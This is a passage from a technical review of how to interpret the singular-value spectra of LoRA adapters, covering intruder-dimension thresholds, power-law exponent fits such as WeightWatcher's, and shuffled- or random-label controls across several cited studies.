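Xie and Alanwar trained 18 adapters on seven base models, with nominal ranks of 16 and 256, for 1,000 steps each. They trained fourteen on math problems and four on general instructions. In each of 9,840 scans, one per adapted matrix, they tried 25 values of s over a hundredfold range and recorded the first that gave an intruder among the top ten directions, at a cutoff of 0.5, as the measured threshold. Before running the scans, they required at least 70% of predictions to fall within a factor of two of the measured threshold, and predicted and measured thresholds to have a rank correlation of at least 0.6 across an adapter's layers.

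The null met both, with 82% accuracy and a correlation of 0.66, although the confidence interval for the correlation extends down to 0.58. Both figures are averages over adapters, so they largely reflect the mixture-of-experts model, which accounted for almost two thirds of the scans and had by far the best accuracy, at 98–99%.

| Predictor of the threshold | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation |
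|---|---|---|
| Random-direction null, full edge | 82% | 0.66 |
| The adapter's median measured threshold, for every layer | 83% | none |
| Largest singular value of W in place of θ̄ | 71% | 0.72 |
| Random-direction null, bulk edge | – | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean of the two edges | 98% | 0.83 |

The constant predictor in the second row does slightly better than the null on the first measure because the thresholds within one adapter are similar, so a typical value is usually within a factor of two. It isn't a practical alternative, since finding the median requires the scans it is supposed to replace. But because a constant does this well, the 82% is weak evidence that the null explains anything about individual layers.

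The ranking is a better test, because a constant can't be used to predict which layers will produce intruders first. The full-edge version ranks layers no better than the rule based on W's largest singular value, which has a rank correlation of 0.72. The stronger evidence comes from OLMo-2, where some matrices have large isolated singular values as in the example. Using the bulk edge there raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.82, so the rest of the spectrum carries information beyond the largest singular value.

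Xie and Alanwar chose the geometric mean after seeing these results, so its 98% figure needed a separate test. On six public adapters trained by other people, the geometric mean was accurate to within a factor of two 99.7% of the time. There is no obvious theoretical reason for it to work so well. For the made-up matrix, it gives a threshold of 216, which is about three times too high.

The null can also predict which layers have intruders at the adapter's actual strength, s = 1. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) averaged 0.89 over the 14 adapters that had layers both with and without intruders. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen layer with an intruder gets a higher predicted risk than one without. A constant predictor would score 0.5.

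### Why trained adapters cross the threshold early

In the Transformer models trained to predict the next word, intruders typically appeared at a lower strength than predicted, by a factor of 1.2 in Qwen and Mistral and 1.5 in Llama and OLMo-2. Of 24 adapters, including the six public ones, 22 had intruders below the predicted strength. The grid of s values can't be the cause, because recording the first grid point with an intruder can only make the measured threshold too high.

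Xie and Alanwar accounted for most of the deviation by replacing the null's assumptions with measurements, one at a time, in 3,992 scans. The median ratio of measured to predicted threshold was 0.80 when the prediction assumed random directions, and 0.90 when it used the actual overlaps between the update's top direction and the pretrained singular vectors. The exact equation gives more weight to overlaps with strong pretrained directions, so an update that is more aligned with them needs less strength to produce an outlier.

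The null follows only the adapter's strongest direction, but any of the r directions might be the first to become an intruder. The next correction included them all, which raised the ratio to 0.95 and left a gap smaller than one step of the grid. Alignment thus accounts for about half of the original gap, and multiple directions account for about a quarter. Xie and Alanwar call the effect an "anti-alignment bias", which is confusing because alignment explains only part of it.

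The early arrival is good evidence that the learned directions are not random, but it doesn't show that they encode the task. The update's input directions come from the layer's inputs, and these can line up with W whatever the labels are. Every adapter in the comparison was trained on real labels, so the results can't separate the effect of the labels from that of the inputs.

### Learning rate, rank and full fine-tuning

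The share of matrices with intruders depends heavily on training settings. For Mistral-7B adapters of nominal rank 256, trained on the same math data, Xie and Alanwar found intruders in none of the matrices at a learning rate of 0.000025, in 27% at 0.0001, in 91% at 0.0002 and in 100% at 0.0008. The task had a smaller effect. At a learning rate of 0.0002, the share was 61% for summarization, 68% for chat, 79% for code and 91% for math.

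The base model mattered as much as the learning rate. With the same settings and math data, none of OLMo-2's matrices had intruders at nominal rank 256. A difference in intruder counts between a Mistral adapter and an OLMo-2 adapter would therefore mostly reflect the pretrained models.

Raising the nominal rank of the Mistral adapters from 8 to 256 increased the share from 49% to 91%. The thresholds do not depend on the rank, but the strength of the update's top direction rose from 0.72 to 1.14 times the median threshold. At nominal rank 64, changing the scaling factor from lora_alpha/r to lora_alpha/√r increased the share from 66% to 96%.

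Shuttleworth and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their RoBERTa adapters, intruders were common at nominal ranks up to 16 and rare or absent at 64. But they set lora_alpha to 2r and kept its product with the learning rate constant, so the learning rate was 64 times lower at nominal rank 64 than at nominal rank 1. When they set lora_alpha to 8 at every rank, even the high-rank adapters had many intruders. The lower learning rate could therefore explain much of the apparent benefit of high rank.

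The update's concentration also matters, because the threshold applies to its top direction rather than its total energy. For the same total energy, a more concentrated adapter has a stronger top direction and should produce intruders sooner. When Shuttleworth and colleagues froze A with all its singular values equal to 1 and trained only B, the number of intruders fell sharply. They suggest that multiplying two trained factors amplifies the unevenness of both. Liu and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that the training rule can also change concentration.

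Full fine-tuning spreads its changes over many more directions. Xie and Alanwar trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data for the same number of steps. Measured by the participation ratio, the updates used about 385 directions in Qwen and 345 in Llama. Outside the leading pretrained directions, the strongest part of the update had a median strength of 0.005θ̄ in Qwen and 0.008θ̄ in Llama. At most 0.5% of the matrices had intruders.

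They attribute the difference from LoRA to this spreading, but it probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Concentrating an update with a participation ratio of 385 into a single direction, at the same energy, would increase its top singular value by a factor of at most √385, or about 20. That would raise it from 0.005θ̄ to 0.1θ̄, still far below the threshold. The full-size updates must also have been weak for these layers, unless much of their energy was in the leading pretrained directions, which this measurement leaves out.

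### Intruders, forgetting and learning

Intruders can affect a model's behavior. Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down the strongest intruder in each matrix of fine-tuned models and measured forgetting, the rise in loss on text like that used in pretraining. In a RoBERTa adapter trained to recognize duplicate questions, reducing the intruders to 70% of their strength removed a third of the forgetting and left accuracy unchanged. Scaling down neighboring pretrained directions instead made forgetting worse.

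Intruders can also contain some of what the adapter learned, so larger reductions can lower accuracy. In a LLaMA2-7B adapter of nominal rank 16 trained on math, shrinking the intruders to 30% of their original size removed 47% of the forgetting but also 15% of the accuracy. Across the paper's RoBERTa runs with different learning rates, the number of intruders had a rank correlation of 0.97 with forgetting but no significant correlation with test accuracy.

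Xie and Alanwar found that the damage was concentrated in the layers above their thresholds. In the Mistral adapter of nominal rank 256, strengthening the update only in those layers raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, from 4.9 to 9,340. Adding the same total amount of update to the other layers raised it only to 39. In Qwen and Llama, strengthening the layers above the threshold increased perplexity only about 1.5 times as much as strengthening the others.

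They also used the thresholds to limit lora_alpha in each layer of the Mistral adapter, which reduced the rise in perplexity from fine-tuning by 62% without harming task performance. A uniform reduction of the same average size worked about equally well, and halving the learning rate worked better. The benefit therefore came mainly from weakening the update overall, rather than from knowing which layers were at risk.

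The clearest evidence about what intruders mean comes from synthetic updates, which involved no training. Xie and Alanwar built five kinds for about 24 Qwen matrices, gave all five the same energy within each matrix, and increased their strength in the same way as for the trained adapters. They chose the energy so that an update with a single direction would reach the threshold at s = 0.5.

| Synthetic update | Result |
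|---|---|
| One random direction | intruders in every matrix, at a median s of 0.50 |
| Sixteen random directions | intruders, but at about three times the strength |
| One direction aligned with the top pretrained directions | no intruders at any strength |
| Several directions aligned with the top pretrained directions | no intruders at any strength |
| One direction aligned with weaker pretrained directions | an outlier at s of about 0.50, but no intruder |

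The first row shows that a strong, concentrated update in a random direction is enough to create an intruder. These updates used no training data, so their intruders could not represent anything learned. Conversely, the aligned updates show that a strong change to the weights can leave no intruder. An adapter could learn a task by strengthening directions that W already has, and a search for intruders would miss it.

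## Power-law fits to adapter spectra

Another way to interpret a spectrum is to fit a power law to its largest values and treat the slope as a sign of how well training went. Researchers developed this method for full weight matrices. It works poorly on adapters, which have few singular values to fit and can have a "well-trained" slope even when trained on random labels.

### Heavy-tailed self-regularization

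Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that training limits how freely a network fits its data, even without an explicit penalty on the weights. They called this self-regularization and argued that it can be seen in the squared singular values λ of each weight matrix. They modeled the matrix as noise plus signal and described six phases of increasing self-regularization.

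| Phase | Spectrum of the weight matrix |
|---|---|
| Random-like | matches the Marchenko-Pastur law |
| Bleeding-out | a few values lie just beyond the bulk |
| Bulk and spikes | clear outliers stand apart from the bulk |
| Bulk-decay | the bulk's upper edge blurs into a tail |
| Heavy-tailed | a power law fits the tail, and no edge separates signal from noise |
| Rank collapse | one or a few values dominate, and most others nearly vanish |

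In a power law with tail exponent α, the density at a value λ is proportional to λ^(−α), so the number of values above a level t is proportional to t^(−(α−1)). Doubling t leaves half as many values above it if α = 2, and a quarter as many if α = 3. A smaller α therefore means a heavier tail.

A trained network can still have layers with random-like spectra. Martin and Mahoney trained a small image classifier repeatedly on the same images, reducing the batch size (the number of examples per training step) from 500 to 2. At a batch size of 500, the spectra of the fully connected layers were random-like even after training. As the batch size fell, the spectra gradually became heavy-tailed and test accuracy rose.

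Later work turned the phases into ranges for α. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) treats 2 to 4 as healthy, below 2 as a sign of overfitting and rank collapse, and above 4 as under-trained or nearly random. Slides from Calculation Consulting, Martin's firm, give a wider range of 2 to 6 for well-trained layers, which includes a layer with α = 5 that Preen and Smith would class as under-trained or nearly random. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) uses methods from statistical physics to argue that α = 2 marks ideal learning and the boundary with overfitting.

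### How the fit works

He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, use a standard version of the procedure:

1. Square the singular values to get the λ values.
2. Choose a cutoff λmin, below which the power law need not hold. For each candidate cutoff, fit a power law to the values at or above it and find the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance, the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative distributions. Keep the cutoff with the smallest distance.
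3. Estimate the exponent from the k values at or above the cutoff, as α = 1 + k/Σ ln(λ/λmin).
4. Fit an exponential distribution to the same values, and compare how probable the data are under each fit. He and colleagues call a tail heavy only if the power law does better and the p-value for the difference is below 0.1.

For example, the eight values 1, 1.07, 1.15, 1.26, 1.41, 1.63, 2 and 2.83 are built to follow a power law with α = 3 and a cutoff at 1, so the number of values at or above each one falls as its inverse square. Their logarithms add up to 3.02, which makes the estimate of α 1 + 8/3.02 = 3.65. The exponential fits these values slightly better than the power law does, with a log-likelihood of −3.15 compared with −3.21, so the sample would fail the fourth step even though it was built to follow a power law.

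The exponential is also fairly easy to rule out as an alternative to the power law, but a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a normal distribution, is harder. Hodgkinson, Wang and Mahoney (2025), in *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*, acknowledge that data are often insufficient to distinguish log-normal tails from power laws, and that a power law with an exponential cutoff can describe trained weight matrices better than a pure power law.

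### Too few values

The standard error of the exponent is about (α − 1)/√k, where k is the number of values in the tail. An adapter of nominal rank 8 has at most eight tail values, so for α = 3 the standard error is at least 2/√8, or 0.71. At that minimum, the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 4.4, which includes values in Preen and Smith's ranges for overfitted, healthy and nearly random layers. At nominal rank 64, the standard error is still at least 0.25. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 400 tail values, far more than most adapters have.

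Even this formula understates the error for very small samples. If eight independent values are drawn from a power law with α = 3 and the smallest is used as the cutoff, the estimate averages about 3.7, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Searching for the best cutoff adds uncertainty, because each candidate leaves a different set of values to fit.

A good fit is also easier to get with few values. He et al. treat a tail as heavy when its KS distance is below C/√k, where k is the number of values in the tail and C is a constant set by simulation. Their experiments used translation models of width 400. The threshold for a tail of 16 values is five times as high as for a tail of 400, which would let many more shapes pass.

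### What the exponent measures in an adapter

With so few values, the fitted exponent α depends heavily on the smallest one included. If an adapter's singular values are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale and the fit uses all of them, α = 1 + 2/L, where L is the natural logarithm of the largest λ divided by the smallest. An exponent between 2 and 4 then means only that the largest singular value is between 1.4 and 2.7 times the smallest. Singular values that halve at each step would give α = 1.2 at nominal rank 8, which an analyst would take as a sign of overfitting.

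The exponent can also miss strong concentration. For the earlier made-up adapter, whose λ values are 100 and fifteen 1s, the formula gives 1 + 16/ln 100, or about 4.5. This is above the range of 2 to 4, so the adapter would count as nearly random, even though its stable rank is only 1.15.

### WeightWatcher and LoRA

Martin's open-source tool WeightWatcher automates these fits. Its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *The WeightWatcher tool for predicting the accuracy of Deep Neural Networks*, describes an experimental LoRA option that can either multiply the two factors and analyze BA alone, or analyze the pretrained matrix, BA and the merged matrix together. The documentation gives `peft=True` as the setting for each mode in different places, so users should check the layer names in the output, where results for the product have the tag "lora_BA".

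Multiplying the factors first is the right choice because the individual singular values of B and A depend on how the adapter happens to split the update between them. The scaling factor γ does not change α for BA alone, since it scales λ and λmin equally. It does affect the merged matrix and the tool's weighted α, which also depends on the size of the largest λ.

According to the documentation, power-law fits need at least 50 values "to make sense". PyPI's *WeightWatcher* page, which covers an older release without the LoRA option, gives the same minimum. The documentation doesn't specify whether the minimum applies to the number of nonzero values or to the size of the matrix. If it applies to nonzero values, only 64 of the common nominal ranks 8, 16, 32 and 64 meets it. If it applies to matrix size, a 4,096 × 4,096 update of nominal rank 8 would meet it with only eight nonzero values.

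In the documentation, Martin advises inspecting plots as well as exponents and discarding any α above 8 as spurious. The tool can also compare a layer's spectrum with that of a copy whose entries have been randomly shuffled. If the shuffled copy still has a large outlier, which the documentation calls a correlation trap, the layer may be badly trained. Shuffling destroys correlations between entries, so an outlier that survives must come from the values of the entries themselves, for example from a few very large ones.

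For adapters, the check could still reveal unusually large entries in BA. But shuffling BA's entries also removes the rank limit, so a difference between the original and shuffled spectra isn't evidence of learning.

### Exponents without learning

A better comparison is a fit to rank-limited adapters with no learned structure. The table gives approximate exponents for m = n = 4,096, based on the singular values predicted by random-matrix theory. It includes products of two Gaussian factors, whose singular values are nearly equal, and the earlier adapter trained by plain gradient descent on uninformative labels and inputs with half their energy in one direction.

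| Adapter | Nominal rank | α from all nonzero values | α from the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian factors | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| Gaussian factors | 64 | 3.9 | 8 |
| Uninformative labels, uneven inputs | 16 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Uninformative labels, uneven inputs | 64 | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Fitting a power law to all 64 singular values gives purely random factors an exponent just inside the healthy range. The exponent drops from 7 at nominal rank 16 to 3.9 at nominal rank 64 because the singular values spread out more as the rank grows, although neither adapter has learned anything. An analyst comparing adapters of different ranks could mistake this drop for a sign of better training.

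Choosing the cutoff by KS distance would probably correct this error for Gaussian factors. Their λ values cluster around the middle of the range, while a power law has its highest density at the cutoff. At nominal rank 64, the KS distance is about 0.20 for a fit to all the values and about 0.14 for a fit to the top half. The procedure should therefore select a higher cutoff and give an exponent of around 8 or more, which correctly marks the factors as random.

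It would not correct the error for the adapter trained on uninformative labels. α stays between 2 and 4 whether the fit uses all of the adapter's values or only the top half, because the strong input direction produces one very large singular value. That value adds ln 17, or about 2.8, to the sum of logarithms at nominal rank 16, and about 4.2 at nominal rank 64. A plot would show a single outlier above a narrow cluster, but judged by the exponent alone, the layer would seem well trained.

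The standard error is also unreliable for these nulls, because the formula assumes independent values and the singular values of random matrices tend not to fall close together. For Gaussian factors at nominal rank 64, the formula gives about 0.36 when the fit uses all the values, but the estimate would vary by only about 0.1 between random draws. It is safer to simulate rank-limited adapters and apply the entire fitting procedure, including the choice of cutoff, to each one.

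Some useful adapters also have exponents that look random. For example, Park and Lee's binary adapters did well on benchmarks, but a power-law fit would show no heavy tail in their spectra.

### The case for heavy tails

Defenders of the method have good reasons to think heavy tails are informative about full weight matrices. Hodgkinson and colleagues offer a theory of how these tails arise. In an unstructured random matrix, eigenvalues repel one another, which keeps them inside a bulk with a sharp edge. Structure in the matrix weakens the repulsion and lets the eigenvalues spread into a tail. In their model, a very large value of the parameter κ gives the Marchenko-Pastur law, and smaller values give heavier tails.

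By lowering κ and allowing for correlations in the data, they reproduced the progression from random-like to heavy-tailed spectra in a small image classifier. This shows that one family of distributions can describe most of the phases. It is weaker evidence about learning, because anything that restricts the matrix can lower κ, including the network's design. In their calculations, even requiring a matrix to be diagonal reduces κ to zero.

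*Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) connects spectra to accuracy more directly. It uses Bayesian statistics to derive a score for the final layer, and a lower score should mean a better model. When the score's one free setting is optimal, the score equals a constant plus half the logarithm of the ratio of the λ values' arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.71 across image classifiers trained on ImageNet, −0.66 for the Pythia language models and −0.77 for Qwen3.5.

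The result for image classifiers is the most convincing of the three. Each language family had only six models, so a rank correlation needs an absolute value of about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The score also failed for vision transformers and for models trained with dropout before the final layer. Wilson and colleagues report correlations above 0.9 between the score and test error during training, but they set the free parameter using the point where test error was lowest. Their theory also predicts an optimal tail heaviness, so a heavier tail is not always better.

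This score cannot be applied directly to an adapter. The geometric mean of BA's λ values is zero whenever the nominal rank is below the size of the matrix, which makes the score infinite. Using only the nonzero values doesn't help, because the score is then best when they are all equal, and random factors would get a nearly perfect score.

Experiments that alter the weights provide stronger evidence that the top of the spectrum matters. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (Shihab, Akhter and colleagues, 2026) deleted the strongest 1% of singular directions from matrices in selected layers of four language models. On five reasoning benchmarks, the models kept 42% to 89% of their original scores. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the deletion lowered scores more than the average of five controls with matched spectra but random directions, and 18 of the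 differences were statistically significant.

The controls had matched spectra, so the extra damage came from the learned directions rather than the shape of the tail. Shihab and colleagues used α below 2.5 as one of two criteria for selecting layers, so the exponent may help locate important layers. But their theorem about attention relies on the participation ratio, and they reject a universal threshold on α.

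Adapters play only a small part in this research. Martin and Hinrichs mention the risk of overfitting with LoRA as a motivation, but they test their theory on full weight matrices. Shihab and colleagues also tried a LoRA initialization based on the pretrained model's spectral tail. It reached target scores sooner than standard LoRA and PiSSA, but the confidence intervals for the final scores overlapped. This result is evidence about how to initialize an adapter, but it doesn't show what the exponent of a trained adapter means.

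### Other sources of heavy tails

The strongest alternative explanation for a power-law spectrum is that it comes from the data. Hodgkinson and colleagues show that if the covariance of the data has a power-law spectrum, a trained feature matrix can inherit the same exponent. They argue that this can't be the whole explanation, because different architectures trained on the same data have different exponents. That objection is reasonable for full networks but matters less for adapters on a single base model, where the architecture is fixed and the question is whether the labels affect the spectrum beyond the effect of the inputs.

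Optimizer noise can also produce heavy tails, even without labels, through a mechanism named after Harry Kesten. Suppose each training step multiplies a weight by either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, and adds a small random push. Over many steps the weight typically shrinks, but occasionally it is multiplied by 1.5 many times in a row and becomes large. In the long run, the probability that its size exceeds a large value t falls as 1/t. If the larger multiplier is 1.3 instead, the probability falls as about 1/t^2.2, so a less volatile optimizer produces a lighter tail.

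Hodgkinson and colleagues doubt that this mechanism explains the spectra of trained weight matrices, because it produces heavy-tailed entries, whereas trained matrices usually have heavy-tailed singular values but ordinary entries. They associate the mechanism mainly with chaotic training. Martin and Mahoney's batch-size experiment shows that optimizer settings affect the spectrum in other ways. But accuracy rose as the tails grew heavier, so the experiment can't separate the direct effect of batch size from the effect of better learning. Extreme weight penalties caused rank collapse in the same network, so explicit regularization can also change the phase.

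More training does not always improve the power-law fit in large language models. In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model from 20 billion to 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. The feed-forward matrices already had power-law tails at 20 billion tokens. The fit then worsened as training continued and the model improved. The spectra of attention heads developed outliers and several narrow peaks, which a single exponent cannot describe.

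Borodin and colleagues also tested whether the exponent identifies important attention heads after further training on math. They returned heads to their pretrained state in different orders and measured the loss of accuracy. Ordering the heads by α or by the KS distance did about as well as ordering them at random.

In another test, they replaced the singular values of the further-trained weights with the pretrained ones and kept the new singular vectors. The model's quality did not change. These models had no adapters, but the result suggests that a power-law exponent fitted to merged LoRA weights may mostly reflect the pretrained model and hardly change even when fine-tuning has taught the model something new.

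## Training on shuffled or random labels

Training an adapter again on the same inputs, with labels unrelated to them, directly tests how much of its spectrum depends on the labels. Comparing the adapter with random matrices or fitting a curve to its spectrum doesn't show this. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues made this kind of control well known in 2017 with *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, in which ordinary networks trained on random labels learned to reproduce them perfectly. As Yunis (2026) explains in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, even small networks can do this, so limited capacity can't be the whole reason that networks generalize from real labels.

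A model trained on random labels still learns the strongest directions of the inputs in its weights, as in the earlier calculation for uninformative labels, and with enough training it also memorizes individual examples. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. If each gets one of ten labels at random, the labels contain about 199,000 bits of information that no general rule can compress. A network that reproduces all the labels has to store that information in its weights.

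Training on random labels is therefore not a noise-only null, and it can leave the model worse than if the adapter had not been trained. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trains adapters to help predict recorded brain activity from what a person was seeing or hearing. With correctly timed recordings, the adapter raised the prediction score by 0.0356. Training on time-shifted recordings changed the model substantially for the worse. It lowered the score by 0.0733 compared with a run in which the adapter's learning rate was zero, and predictions were worse for 996 of 1,000 brain regions.

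### What each control preserves

Researchers use "shuffled" for several different procedures.

| Control | Preserves | Destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted labels | inputs, exact label frequencies | link between inputs and labels |
| Uniformly random labels | inputs | the same link, and the label frequencies |
| Time-shifted targets | inputs, the targets' own pattern over time | alignment between inputs and targets |
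| Half-swapped preferences | prompts and both responses | any consistent preference between the responses |
| Permuted answers | prompts, fluent answers | link between prompt and answer |
| Scrambled text | the words in each document | word order, in the inputs as well as the targets |

The difference between permuted and uniformly random labels matters when some labels are more common than others. Suppose 90% of examples are in class A and 10% in class B. A random permutation leaves about 82% of the labels unchanged, which can look like a failed shuffle even though the labels no longer depend on the inputs. Uniformly random labels match the originals only half the time, but the model also learns from them that the two classes are equally common, which changes the update in a way that training on the real labels would not.

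Replacing every label with a wrong one does not give a null baseline. With two classes, it teaches the model the original task with the answers reversed. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in every pair would likewise teach the opposite preference, so a control has to swap them in a random half of the pairs.

For text generation, permuting the answers among the prompts breaks the link between prompt and answer but leaves each answer fluent. An answer about soup might now follow a question about geography. A language model predicts most words of an answer from the earlier words of the same answer, so it can still learn the answers' tone, format and vocabulary. Comparison with this control therefore isolates the effect of matching answers to prompts, not the whole effect of fine-tuning.

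*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) uses a narrower shuffle. It trains rank-16 adapters on Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, to give a confidence level with each answer. The control permutes only the confidence levels and keeps the answers, architecture and hyperparameters the same. A check before training confirmed that the correlation between the real and permuted levels was between −0.05 and 0.05. Such a check is most useful for small datasets, where a permutation can preserve some of the signal by chance. With 100 examples, about one permutation in 20 leaves a correlation above 0.2 or below −0.2.

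### Random labels in networks trained from scratch

Loftus's *Spectral Signatures of Data Quality* (March 2026) has the most detailed comparison of spectra. Loftus trained a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) on MNIST, once with the real labels and once with labels that the paper calls shuffled but defines as uniformly random. The distinction matters little here because MNIST's ten classes are of similar size. Both networks reached more than 99% accuracy on their training labels. The table describes the input layer's weight matrix, which has 512 singular values.

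| Measure | Before training | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values above the noise edge | 0% | 6.4% | 76% |
| Tail exponent α | 6.5 | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Effective rank from squared values, as a share of the maximum | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Distance from the best-fitting Marchenko-Pastur law | 0.006 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Test accuracy | – | 98.3% | 9.9% |

Training on real labels produced 33 outliers, and training on random labels produced 389. Loftus attributes the difference to the number of directions each task needs. Ten digit classes need only a few, because all the images of a digit change the weights in similar ways. Random labels have no shared structure, so each image changes the weights in its own way, and the changes spread over many directions.

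The 76% probably overstates how many separate directions the network used for memorization. Loftus set the noise edge from the weights before training, so anything that makes the weights larger overall, even pure noise, will push singular values past it. Growth can't be the whole explanation, though, because the distance in the fourth row uses a Marchenko-Pastur law refitted to the trained weights and is still three times as large for random labels as for real ones. The difference also remained when Loftus compared the networks at equal training loss instead of at the end of training.

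Which spectrum is more concentrated depends on the measure and the layer. The network with real labels has the heavier tail by the tail exponent, but the network with random labels is more concentrated by effective rank. In the same paper, effective rank gave the opposite result for an image network with convolutional layers. The effective rank of that network's first fully connected layer fell from 0.985 to 0.691 of its maximum with real labels, but only from 0.984 to 0.933 with random ones.

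Yunis repeated the random-label experiment with an MLP, a VGG image network and an LSTM speech-recognition network. In all three, the middle layers ended with a higher effective rank when the labels were random. The MLP reached zero training error on both sets of labels, so a difference in fit does not explain its result. The LSTM did not fully fit its random labels, which makes that comparison weaker. Yunis defines effective rank as the entropy divided by the ordinary rank, not as the exponential of the entropy. Both definitions put two full-rank matrices of the same size in the same order, but Yunis's values are not comparable with Loftus's.

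Yunis also found a difference in the singular vectors that can't be seen from the singular values. The leading singular vectors of neighboring middle layers became aligned with both real and random labels, but the alignment lasted only with real labels and faded with random ones as training continued. This difference was clearest in the MLP.

### When the exponent predicts accuracy

Loftus also varied the fraction of random labels from 0% to 100% across 21 levels, with three seeds at each. To test whether the exponent of a middle layer predicted test accuracy, Loftus fitted a straight line to 20 of the levels, predicted the one left out, and repeated this for each level. The predictions had an R² of 0.984, compared with 0.750 for effective rank and 0.149 for the best measure based on the size of the weights.

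With clean labels and different training settings, the exponent lost nearly all of this predictive power. Loftus trained 180 combinations of width, depth, learning rate and weight decay, again with three seeds each, and the R² fell to 0.167. The overall size of the weights did slightly better, at 0.219. The R² was low partly because most of these networks had accuracies between 91.1% and 98.6%, which left little variation to predict. But the exponent also failed on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where accuracy varied more, from 62.7% to 78.8%.

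The two results are consistent because the noise experiment varied only the fraction of random labels. That fraction controlled both the exponent and the accuracy, so each predicted the other well. The high R² is strong evidence that the exponent tracks label noise when everything else is fixed, but it doesn't show that an exponent of 3.5 indicates bad labels in a model whose training settings are unknown, as they are for most public adapters.

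The method also worked on natural errors. On a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by human annotators, a detector calibrated on artificial noise estimated the error rate to within 3 percentage points when about 9% of labels were wrong, and to within 9 points when about 40% were. It underestimated the higher rate, probably because people confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, instead of choosing labels at random.

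Most adapters have too few singular values for this measurement, as with the power-law fits discussed earlier. Loftus fits the exponent to the top 10% of the squared singular values, which would be only one or two values for an adapter of nominal rank 16.

### Swapped preferences and scrambled text

Altaf included similar controls in the full fine-tuning experiments described earlier, which measured the update instead of the whole weight matrix. Altaf trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model on 10,000 pairs of responses with DPO, the preference-training method. The control was trained on the same pairs, but with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in a random half of them. Altaf also compared the Wikipedia runs on Qwen and SmolLM2 with runs on the same articles after shuffling the words within each document.

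| Update | Stable rank, share of maximum | Energy in top direction | Size of update | Mean training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, DPO | 0.053 | 5.8% | 1.37 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, half-swapped DPO | 0.055 | 5.7% | 1.37 | 0.83 |
| Qwen, Wikipedia | 0.093 | 4.0% | 12.1 | 2.23 |
| Qwen, scrambled Wikipedia | 0.042 | 9.0% | 12.3 | 5.40 |
| SmolLM2, Wikipedia | 0.020 | 9.6% | 17.4 | 2.52 |
| SmolLM2, scrambled Wikipedia | 0.009 | 21.0% | 20.8 | 5.51 |

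The DPO update and its control are almost the same, although only the DPO model learned the preferences. On about 190 new pairs, the DPO model favored the better response 65% of the time and a second DPO run did so 74% of the time, while the control was at chance, with 51%. The DPO update's top 16 output directions also overlapped with the control's about as much as with the second DPO run's. The subspace overlaps were 0.27 and 0.28, compared with 0.04 for random subspaces.

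This is the clearest evidence that the inputs and the training procedure can produce a structured update even when the labels contain no consistent signal. An analyst who saw only the DPO update would find a stable rank one-eighth that of noise and directions that reappear with a new seed, but could not tell from either fact whether the model had learned any preferences.

The gradients may explain why the two updates are so similar. At the start of DPO, swapping the responses in a pair exactly reverses the sign of its gradient. Under plain gradient descent, the control's early update is therefore a sum of the same matrices as the real one, but with random signs. The random signs cancel whatever the pairs have in common, but the directions with large gradients in individual pairs stay the same and still dominate the sum.

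By the same reasoning, a stronger preference signal should separate the two updates. If 10,000 gradients have a typical size of 1 along some direction and random signs, they add up to about 100. A common component of 0.01 per pair would also add up to 100. The signal in Altaf's run must have been weak, because the mean training loss was 0.69, about what a model with no preference would have (ln 2, or 0.693). Altaf limits the conclusion to the modest preference strength of these runs. The control also shares its unswapped half with the real data. The result shows that a DPO update can look the same without learned preferences, but longer or more effective training might still make the two updates distinguishable.

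Training on scrambled text gave the most concentrated updates. In SmolLM2, a single direction held 21% of the energy on average, and the stable rank was 39 times lower than for noise. The pattern held for every type of weight matrix in both models. Altaf suspected that the update mainly pushed the model toward common words, since word frequency can be learned without word order. In the last third of Qwen's layers, the top direction had an average correlation of 0.33 with word frequency. But the correlation was still 0.25 for instruction tuning and 0.19 for code, so word frequency doesn't explain why the scrambled run stands out.

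Another possible explanation is that the model had to stop relying on word order. That would require a similar correction at nearly every position in the text, and the repeated correction would build up in only a few directions. Nobody has tested this explanation. Altaf ran the scrambled-text experiment only once per model, but the difference from ordinary text is far larger than the variation between seeds in Altaf's other runs, where the stable rank changed by at most 0.0014.

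### Why the results seem to conflict

Random labels spread the changes over more directions in Loftus's MLP, while scrambled text concentrated them in fewer directions in Altaf's models. The two settings are quite different, so these results don't contradict each other.

The most important difference is probably how well the models fit their data. Loftus's network saw each image 30 times and reproduced nearly all of its random labels, which takes many directions. Altaf's model never came close to predicting the scrambled text. Its loss of 5.4 corresponds to choosing among about 220 equally likely words or word fragments, compared with about 9 for ordinary Wikipedia text. When a model can't fit its data, its errors stay large and keep strengthening the same dominant directions. In the earlier example of a single linear layer, the top direction's share of the energy fell from 90% early in training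 to half later, even though the uninformative labels didn't change.

The DPO control fits neither pattern because it was trained on each pair only once. It had little chance to memorize individual pairs, so one would not expect the spread that Loftus found.

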